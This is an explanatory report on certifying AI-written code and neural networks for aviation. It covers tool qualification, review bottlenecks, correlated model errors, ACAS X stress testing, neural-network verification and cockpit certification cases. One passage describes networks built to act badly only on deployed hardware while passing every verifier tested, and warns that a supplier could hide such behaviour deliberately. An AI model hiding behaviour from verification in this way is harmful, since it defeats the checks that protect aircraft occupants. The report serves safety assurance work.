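Level 1 has 76 objectives and level 5 has 14. At level 5, the company needs no evidence of how the tool's developers built it. The middle row is stricter for the most critical software because DO-178C relies on several checks to catch each error, as Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*. Dropping one of those checks means relying more on the tool.

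A company can reuse a qualification without further work only if the tool's version, its requirements and its working environment all stay the same. If only the environment changes, for example to a new workstation, the company can show that the earlier tests still represent the way it uses the tool. If the tool itself changes, the company must analyse the effects and repeat the verification that those effects require. Zietsman stresses that the burden of proof is on the applicant.

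The rule on changes is awkward for language models because vendors replace them every few months, and each new version is a changed tool. When a conventional code generator changes, engineers can see which translation rules are different and retest those. A retrained model has no such list, so retesting only part of it is hard to justify. Treating the model like a compiler and checking everything it produces is simpler.

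EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI tools in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A company that relies on outputs in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper describes EASA's approach and is not binding, but it makes clear that EASA does not plan to exempt AI tools or ban them.

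### Standards for generated code

Other standards bodies have said less about AI-written code, and some of their positions are known only second-hand. MISRA, a consortium that began in the car industry, publishes rules for writing safer C code, which developers also use in aircraft and medical devices. It has long relaxed some rules for conventional code generators. For example, one rule forbids names that differ only in lookalike characters, such as a small L and the digit 1. This rule is unnecessary if, according to eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, no human will ever read or edit the generated code. Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, reports that MISRA does not relax its rules for language models and holds their code to the same standard as human-written code, with static analysis (automatic inspection of the source), peer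 review and unit testing. Rozenau's employer, Parasoft, sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in a strict reading.

There is a good technical reason for the distinction. MISRA's introduction to automatic code generation (2025) describes the back-to-back testing that ISO 26262 requires. A conventional generator starts from a model of the control system that engineers can run as a simulation. They run the same test cases on the simulation and the generated code, then compare the results. An English instruction to a language model can't be run, so engineers have nothing to compare the code with until somebody writes a more precise specification.

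Some specialists doubt that AI-written code can meet the main safety standards. In a July 2025 mailing-list exchange titled *AI Hallucination Cases*, the safety consultant Peter Ladkin wrote that the "quick answer" to whether LLM-developed code can satisfy DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508 is no (quoted in Ellims, 2025). He pointed out that IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements for code, and that nobody would believe a model's assurance that it had met them all. This objection is strong against a model working alone, but weaker against a company whose engineers produce the evidence themselves and use the model only for a first draft.

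More specific guidance is coming in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed the specification as a draft in June and mentioned an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until it is published, companies have to apply rules written with other tools in mind.

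### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

If all AI-written code has to be checked, the work of checking grows with the amount of code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted, normally after colleagues review them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

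Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could measure how each person's output changed after starting and subtract the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with further use. Their main estimate of the total gain is about 1.5 times. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, but part of that increase occurred among all developers at once and may have had other causes. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

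The effect on review is easier to see:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If the percentages and the totals start from the same months, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

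The company did not see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. This is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents, and code that is hard to maintain. Waiting for customers to find the remaining bugs may be sensible for a company that sells business software online, but an aircraft manufacturer can't do that.

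Open-source AI projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active accounts cause it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so some of these people evidently skipped review even then.

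Aerospace America argues that the same thing is now happening in the safety-critical industry, with production moving faster than the processes that justify confidence in the product. The article gives no measurements, and the company in He and colleagues' study was not building anything safety-critical, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the industry. An avionics company has less freedom to respond as that company did, because DO-178C's objectives apply to all of its code, however quickly it is written. If it replaced a required human review with an AI reviewer, the AI reviewer would need qualification as a tool. More likely, code will queue for human review, in which case faster coding saves much less time than it seems to.

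### Why one model should not write both the code and the tests

Having AI write the tests as well would shorten the queue. *On the risk of coding before testing*, a 2026 study of this workflow, describes how developers often ask a model for a program and then ask the same model to test it, with the generated code as the main guide to the expected results. If the code is wrong, the tests may require the wrong behaviour.

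*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes a function that compares two pieces of text. The correct version compares their characters, while the faulty one uses a built-in equality check that can treat identical text as different when it is stored in different kinds of object. When the researchers gave a model the faulty version, it treated the fault as intended behaviour and wrote a test that a correct program would fail. However, most of the generated tests that passed on faulty code also passed on the repaired code, so they did no harm but did not find the bug. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models wrote substantially fewer bug-detecting tests when they saw the faulty code than when they saw the correct version.

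DO-178C avoids part of this problem by requiring engineers to derive tests from the requirements. A model that writes tests from the requirements alone can't copy a mistake from the code. But it can still misread an ambiguous requirement the same way when writing the code and the test, and then the test will pass even though the code is wrong.

Programs written separately by people can also fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification without talking to each other. The program decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Of the 27 versions, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs, about ten times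 as many as one would expect if their failures were independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a few kinds of fault caused most of these joint failures, and that programmers who share training and reference materials tend to misinterpret things in the same way. It also cites Les Hatton's later work, which showed that several versions can be worth having even if their failures are not independent. So a second version helps, but much less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

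Two language models have far more in common than two students do, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

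Two studies from 2026 found that models also tend to make the same errors in other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

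None of these three studies tested code. Multiple-choice questions also exaggerate agreement, because with only three wrong options, two random guessers who are both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time. Still, even a moderate correlation would make shared mistakes much more common. Suppose one model misreads 1 requirement in 100 when writing code, and another misreads 1 in 100 when writing tests. Both would misread the same requirement 1 time in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but 1 time in 200 if the second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes.

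Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a Zero Accident Future* describes a product that uses three AI agents to repair violations of the MISRA rules. One proposes a fix, one reviews it and one checks compliance, before a human looks at the result. Giving agents different roles is useful, but if the same model runs all three, the reviewer may well miss the same errors as the agent that proposed the fix. As Pothon describes DO-330's supporting material, a company that uses a qualified tool to check an unqualified one should make sure that a single error can't affect both, for example by using separate teams or different technical approaches. For generated code, that would mean having a human write the tests, or using a checker that is not a language model.

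### Using AI to make proofs cheaper

Formal verification is the most promising check of that kind. Engineers state in a precise language what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input. A proof checker, a fairly small conventional program, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. DO-178C has a supplement on formal methods, so aviation companies can already use proofs as part of their certification evidence.

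Few teams have used machine-checked proofs to verify large programs, because writing the proofs took so much expert labour. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Australian researchers verified in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Much of that work was finding steps that the proof checker would accept, and language models have become good at this. Their unreliability matters less here than elsewhere, because the checker rejects a bad step and the model can try again.

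This fits the rules on tools well. The proof checker verifies the model's output, so the company would need to qualify the checker but not the model. Shared misconceptions between models also stop mattering at this stage, since no number of models can vote a false proof past the checker. (All this applies to ordinary code, as proofs about neural networks are much more limited.)

People still have to read the statement that the model has proved. Suppose an engineer asks for a routine that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and its proof would be valid, so the engineer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This mistake is easy to spot, but the specification of a flight-control program is much longer. If a model drafts that too, reviewers must read it as carefully as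 they would have read the code, though it should be shorter than the code.

A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the code. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and some hand-written assembly code worked correctly. These assumptions can be wrong. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found that every compiler sometimes produced wrong code. One was CompCert, which is mostly proven correct, and its errors were in the parts that the proof did not cover.

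The largest gap is in the requirements, because proving that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. Boeing could have produced such a proof for the MCAS code, and Airbus for the A320's spoiler rule, without finding what was wrong with either specification.

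## Aircraft collision avoidance: stress testing and mathematical proof

Airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend if one gets dangerously close. The United States has required one on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats since 1991, according to *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022). The established system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows rules that engineers devised by hand.

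Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), takes its advice from a precomputed table. Engineers write a mathematical model of how aircraft tend to move and assign penalties to near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then scores each possible instruction for every situation in a huge grid of positions and speeds, based on how well the instruction would turn out on average. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the instruction with the best score. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives only vertical advice, while ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can also advise turns.

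Nobody chose the individual entries in the ACAS X table. Reviewers can read the model and the costs, but they can't judge millions of entries one by one, and they face a similar difficulty with neural networks. Researchers have therefore used ACAS X to try two checks beyond ordinary testing: a directed search for failures and mathematical proof.

### Searching for likely near-collisions

In aviation, a near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) quotes simulations of nearly six million encounters, with about 2.2 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters using TCAS and 1.7 using ACAS X. In another set of simulations, ACAS X gave less than half as many alerts as TCAS. If those figures are right, delaying ACAS X for more checks also carries a safety risk, although TCAS already prevents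 most collisions.

Random simulation on that scale can estimate how often a system fails, but it is a slow way to find out how. Lee and colleagues wrote a program that looks for failures directly. They call the method adaptive stress testing, and it works like this:

1. The simulator puts two aircraft on courses likely to bring them close together, each with a prototype of ACAS X on board.
2. At each simulated second, the search program picks the disturbances. Here these are the pilots' own manoeuvres, such as a turn or a faster climb. A statistical model built from US radar records gives the probability of each.
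3. ACAS X reacts. The simulated pilots obey its first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.
4. The run ends at a near-collision or after 50 steps, and the program receives a score.
5. The program repeats the encounter up to 2,000 times. It returns more often to openings that scored well, but still tries neglected ones.

A near-collision earns a large bonus. A run without one earns a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft, so runs that come nearer to a failure score higher. Each step also adds log p to the score, where p is the probability of the chosen disturbance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a near-collision, the most probable one scores highest. For example, the log terms total about −4.6 for a failure that needs two manoeuvres with probability 0.1 each, and about −7.6 for one that needs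 manoeuvres with probabilities 0.5 and 0.001, so the first failure scores higher.

Without the probability term, the search would mostly return implausible cases, such as another pilot diving at the aircraft in the last second. No system can prevent every collision of that kind.

The method doesn't require knowing how the tested system works inside, so it would also work on a neural network. The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with its internal state hidden, so the search program controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. It returned to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the start.

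Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near-collision in 18. In one of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb. The instruction had been sensible when ACAS X gave it, but the pilot's aircraft was now below the other one and climbed towards it. In other cases, a pilot first manoeuvred against the instruction, or suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely.

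With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some occurred because ACAS X systems coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages to determine which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. Each then got the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The development team already knew about this problem and was working on it.

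The encounters started from dangerous positions, and the program then looked for the worst plausible continuation, so these percentages aren't failure rates. They are useful for comparison with random simulation, which found no near-collisions in the same computing time on the same laptop.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the program for finding encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. ACAS X, the newer system, is therefore better overall but worse in some situations. One reason is that it waits longer before alerting pilots. This spares them many unnecessary alerts, but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

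The results depend on the simulator. Its sensors had no noise, and its pilots always complied in the end. It also left out the early warnings that ACAS X gives about nearby traffic, so real pilots would get into some of these situations less often than the model predicts. A search that finds no near-collisions may still have missed one, and only a proof can rule that out.

### From a table to small networks

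Interest in proof grew out of a shortage of memory. The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers reduced it by a factor of about 180. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the latest models of one widely used flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The drone switches between networks based on its previous instruction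 and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

This is an unusually favourable case for machine learning because developers can check the network's output against the table, whereas developers of a pedestrian detector have no such reference. But the table covers only the points of a grid, and the network also accepts any values in between, so testers can't try every input. Earlier certification work on ACAS X had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that the networks never misbehave.

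### Proving a property by hand

To verify a network, engineers write a property as limits on its inputs and outputs. A program called a solver then searches for an input within the limits that produces a forbidden output. The solver finds such an input (a counterexample), proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Most nodes in these networks multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add the results. If the total is positive, the node passes it on. Otherwise, it passes on zero. Engineers call such a node a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

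Consider a network with one input x, two such nodes and one output y, much like an example that Katz and colleagues use:

- The first node computes a = max(0, x).
- The second node computes b = max(0, −x).
- The output is y = a + b.

Suppose x is the intruder's position in kilometres, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and y should be its distance to the side. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.

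A solver can start by bounding each node separately. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because it ignores that a and b cannot both be 1 for the same x.

The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range, and the solver proves this without testing any of them.

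Another property, that y is always at least 0.5, is false. In the first case y = x, so the solver can return x = 0.2 as a counterexample. Anyone can check this by running the network.

Two nodes gave at most four combinations of "positive" and "zero", but the 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network give up to 2^300, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver, Reluplex, is designed to avoid splitting nodes into cases. It temporarily allows a node's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch, and splits the node into two cases only after repeated repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

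### What Reluplex proved and refuted

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
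| Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four properties about particular regions, such as a strong right turn for a nearby intruder from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted |

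The last counterexample exposed a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the table. Simulations had already suggested this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations in the second row arose because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous instruction, even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable, so the fault was in the property rather than the networks.

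In 2017 these were remarkable results, since earlier methods had handled networks with only 10 or 20 hidden nodes. But the properties are narrower than their descriptions suggest. The third applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost exactly head-on, with the drone flying at least 980 feet per second and the intruder at least 960. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would change the drone's heading by less than three degrees before then. The proof is worth having because it shows that the network doesn't give absurd advice just before a collision, but it doesn't show that the network gives useful advice early enough to avoid one.

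### Larger networks and faster solvers

Researchers have compared their solvers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In 2026, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The ACAS Xu networks are still among the benchmarks. Reluplex needed about 110 hours for the 41 proofs in the first row of the table above, while the 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds per question.

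The winner, α,β-CROWN, works similarly to the hand calculation. It uses a graphics processor to compute bounds through the whole network and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Its bounds are much tighter than the simple ones above because it tracks how each node depends on the input.

The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Size is a poor measure of progress here, because the contest included only 18 questions about the largest network, and some concerned changes to a single pixel of an image. Other networks were much smaller than those in use. A benchmark on vision transformers, a modern type of image model, used versions cut down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because full-sized ones are so hard to verify.

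Accuracy is another limit. One benchmark uses image classifiers that researchers trained specially to make proofs easier. The classifier with the best proof results classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that slight pixel changes would leave the correct answer unchanged for only 66.0% of the images.

Solvers, like other programs, have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One newcomer gave 955 such answers, largely because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one, and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent, which is an encouraging result for AI-written code.

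A counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network, but if a tool wrongly answers "proved", the organisers usually notice only if a competing tool finds a counterexample. The count of wrong answers may therefore be too low. Two of the benchmarks address this by including problems whose answers the designers know in advance. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This would also simplify tool qualification for an aircraft maker, which could qualify a small proof checker instead of the solver.

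### When rounding breaks a proof

Proofs about networks usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real processors keep many more digits, so the order of addition makes a smaller difference, but a network adds thousands of numbers.

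The Reluplex solver also uses rounded arithmetic, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every few thousand steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a sound result.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding errors can cause a verifier to wrongly declare a network robust. They took a trained network that a solver had declared robust around certain inputs and used an efficient search to find nearby inputs that changed the network's answer. They also built networks whose structure and weights caused another type of verifier to give wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier must account for every rounding step, both in the network and in its own calculations.

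In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues went further, pointing out that a verifier can handle its own rounding correctly, and so be right about the ideal network, but still be wrong about the deployed one, because the deployed network's output can depend on the order in which a particular processor adds numbers. They built networks that detect such differences and behave badly only when deployed, and every verifier they tested missed the bad behavior.

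This undermines the condition that the tested version is the version that runs, because a different processor or software library makes it a slightly different program, even if the weights are identical. For an honestly trained collision avoidance network, the danger is probably small. Rounding changes the advice only where two options have almost the same score, and either one may be acceptable there. The danger is greater with a network from an untrusted supplier, because someone could have hidden the bad behaviour on purpose.

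The competition has also had to deal with rounding. Its earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when judging counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. If a counterexample's output missed the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise tools that had answered "proved". Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference program that checks the counterexamples also rounds.

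### From one answer to a whole encounter

Even a perfect proof about one network covers only a single output, but avoiding a collision takes a series of outputs over about half a minute, each of which changes the situation for the next. All 42 networks could satisfy the rule against outputting "clear of conflict" and still alternate between left and right turns until the aircraft collided.

To prove that an encounter is safe, researchers combine the networks with a model of how the aircraft move. They start with a set of possible positions and work out every instruction the networks could give in that set. Then they calculate all the positions the aircraft could reach by the next step, and repeat. If none of the resulting sets contains a near-collision, no encounter that begins in the first set can end in one. The calculation has to overestimate the reachable positions at each step, so the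 sets tend to grow. Eventually they may include a near-collision that could never happen, and the proof then fails even if the system is safe.

In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who both worked on Reluplex, published proofs of this kind for simplified, open-source versions of the two systems. Christensen and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison of methods for this problem, which found that no tool could both settle every question and handle large problems.

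Proofs about encounters also depend on assumptions about how pilots behave. The stress tests showed that no system can pass if the model lets the other pilot dive at any moment, but a proof that assumes no sudden dives doesn't cover encounters where one occurs. Engineers have to choose a limit, and Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds shows how much can depend on such a choice.

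### Safety nets

A different approach is to accept that the network makes mistakes and store the right answers for those cases in a "safety net", as Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed for ACAS Xu in 2021. They divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and used solvers to check whether the network matched the table throughout each box. They kept the table's entries for the boxes where they could not show a match. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The safety net was small because the network matched the table about 95% of the time. However, the study covered only one altitude situation and one pair of speeds.

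Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, studied how to make such systems small enough for real aircraft. They used the same simplified versions of ACAS X as Julian and Kochenderfer, and checked every point of the grid instead of boxes:

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
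| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221 MiB |

Both systems fit into 512 megabytes and give the table's answer at every grid point. An answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, while ACAS X needs one per second. A less accurate network requires more stored corrections but doesn't make the system less safe. Overfitting, where a model memorises its training data, isn't a concern either, because the aim was to memorise the table. The researchers therefore trained and tested on the same points.

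Christensen and colleagues argue that this would meet several of the objectives that EASA has proposed for certifying neural networks. Their argument is convincing for the grid points, but aircraft also fly between them. Their system rounds each real situation to the nearest point before looking up the answer, whereas the original table-based systems blend the scores of neighbouring points. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can misplace the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is almost 800 feet sideways, more than the 500 feet that separates a near-collision from a miss. Damour's boxes did not have this gap, because the solvers checked every situation inside them.

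A safety net also copies the table's faults. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in a prototype that used the table itself, so a perfect copy would have had them too. And the method needs a complete table of right answers, which a pedestrian detector doesn't have.

The method may also need too much memory for the full ACAS X. The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 in the simplified system. If the networks still got 99.65% of them right, each would leave about 4.2 million corrections to store. At 13 bytes per correction, in the compact format the researchers suggest for the small version, the corrections for 40 networks would take about 2.2 gigabytes, roughly the size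 of the table the networks were supposed to replace.

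## The first neural networks offered for cockpit certification

The ACAS Xu networks were research prototypes, but companies have submitted two other neural networks to the aviation authorities as products for real cockpits. Collins Aerospace, a large American avionics supplier, submitted a small network that suggests cruising altitudes. Daedalean, a Swiss company, and the American avionics maker Avidyne submitted PilotEye, which uses a camera to look for other aircraft.

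As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the FAA or EASA had certified either product, or any other learned component with a safety role on a civil aircraft. The clearest statement is from late 2025, when *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from AOPA, the American association of private pilots, reported that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

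### An altitude adviser at level D

An airliner's most economical altitude rises during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. It also depends on the wind and temperature. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a good altitude to the pilots. A conventional program can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead.

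In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that Collins chose this function for a trial because little depends on it. The pilots decide whether to follow the suggestion, so the software is level D, the lowest level for which DO-178C sets any objectives.

The FAA deals with novel designs through issue papers, which record how an applicant will show that a design meets the rules. Collins started the process with a white paper that described the network's structure and the function's operating domain. It also covered the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings. The paper included test results showing that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

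The FAA then approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence for the function under several of its equipment standards. This is an agreement about method. Collins still has to apply the method to a finished product and get that product approved, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report that it has. (Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account.)

The trial also avoided the hardest problems. At level D, DO-178C does not require tests to exercise any set amount of the code, so nobody had to decide what code coverage would mean for a network. A conventional algorithm can also do the same job, so the developers have a source of correct answers, as the developers of the ACAS Xu networks did. A network that looks for aircraft in a camera image has neither advantage.

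### PilotEye and its receding date

Many aircraft use a radio system called ADS-B to broadcast their position, which other aircraft can display. Birds don't broadcast, and gliders, drones and older light aircraft often don't either. Avidyne's *PilotEye™ A.I. Vision System* (2023) presents the camera system as an additional way to spot such traffic. AOPA gives the example of a glider descending into a light aircraft's path. The camera detects it early enough for the pilot to make an unhurried turn.

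Avidyne (2021) announced PilotEye in July 2021. Hughes (2023) reported in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* that the company hoped for FAA certification that year. In *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, Warwick later gave the expected date as the end of 2024 or early 2025. By late 2025, according to AOPA, PilotEye had passed two of the four certification audits, and the third had been due to start that summer.

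The first two audits usually cover the plans and the development work, and the third covers verification. So the project had reached the stage where a neural network differs most from ordinary software. The FAA and EASA are reviewing PilotEye at the same time, and each follows the other's progress. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that no one had tried the new certification concepts in practice before this project.

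In January 2026, the Dutch drone maker Destinus bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) promised to continue the civil work. It also expects the purchase to speed up military uses, for which drones don't need a certificate from the FAA or EASA.

The delay also carries a safety risk, because pilots without PilotEye must spot silent traffic by eye, and they sometimes fail. If PilotEye missed an aircraft, pilots would be no worse off than before, provided they kept looking out of the window. But if they come to trust the camera and look out less, a system that misses one glider in ten could make flying more dangerous. The condition that a mistake does more harm than the delay is therefore much less certain for PilotEye than it was for MCAS.

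### Why DO-178C does not fit

The program that runs a neural network is short and ordinary. Engineers could check it under DO-178C fairly easily, but they would learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a glider.

That ability depends on the weights, the adjustable values that Gouverneur says number in the millions in Daedalean's system. No weight or line of the program comes from a particular requirement, unlike the 72 knots in the A320's spoiler rule. Cofer (2023) therefore called the traceability objectives irrelevant.

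Test coverage also fails as a check on neural networks. The program's main decision is whether a node's total is above zero. In a network with thousands of nodes, a single photograph produces both outcomes many times. That one test would satisfy even the strict level A measure, even if the photograph showed only empty sky. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about neurons, since every neuron takes part to some degree in processing every input.

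Cofer objects that full coverage of a network can't reveal unintended behaviour or a shortage of training data. An applicant could meet the coverage objective honestly and still have no evidence that the network works.

### Learning assurance along the W

EASA's replacement, learning assurance, covers the planned steps a developer takes to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA describes it most fully in 283 pages of guidance published in 2024.

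Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from the system requirements to the code, and the right side goes back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for the learned model, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a version for the coming industry standard in which the first V ends with a trained and verified model on the developer's computers, and the second turns that model into part of an aircraft.

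The developer first writes requirements for the model and describes its operating domain. For a traffic detector, this would include the distances, weather, light and backgrounds in which it has to find aircraft. The developer then writes requirements for the data, such as how complete and accurate they must be and how reliably people must label them. Training, adjusting the model during development, and the final test each use separate data. If near-identical frames from one flight are in both the training and test sets, the test score will be too high.

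Training happens on the ground, and the developer records enough about it to trace any version of the model back to its raw data and settings. An auditor investigating a strange result can then find out what the network learned from. A company must qualify its training software only if it wants to cite that software's reliability as evidence. EASA prefers that companies rely on checking the finished model, much as aerospace companies treat their compilers.

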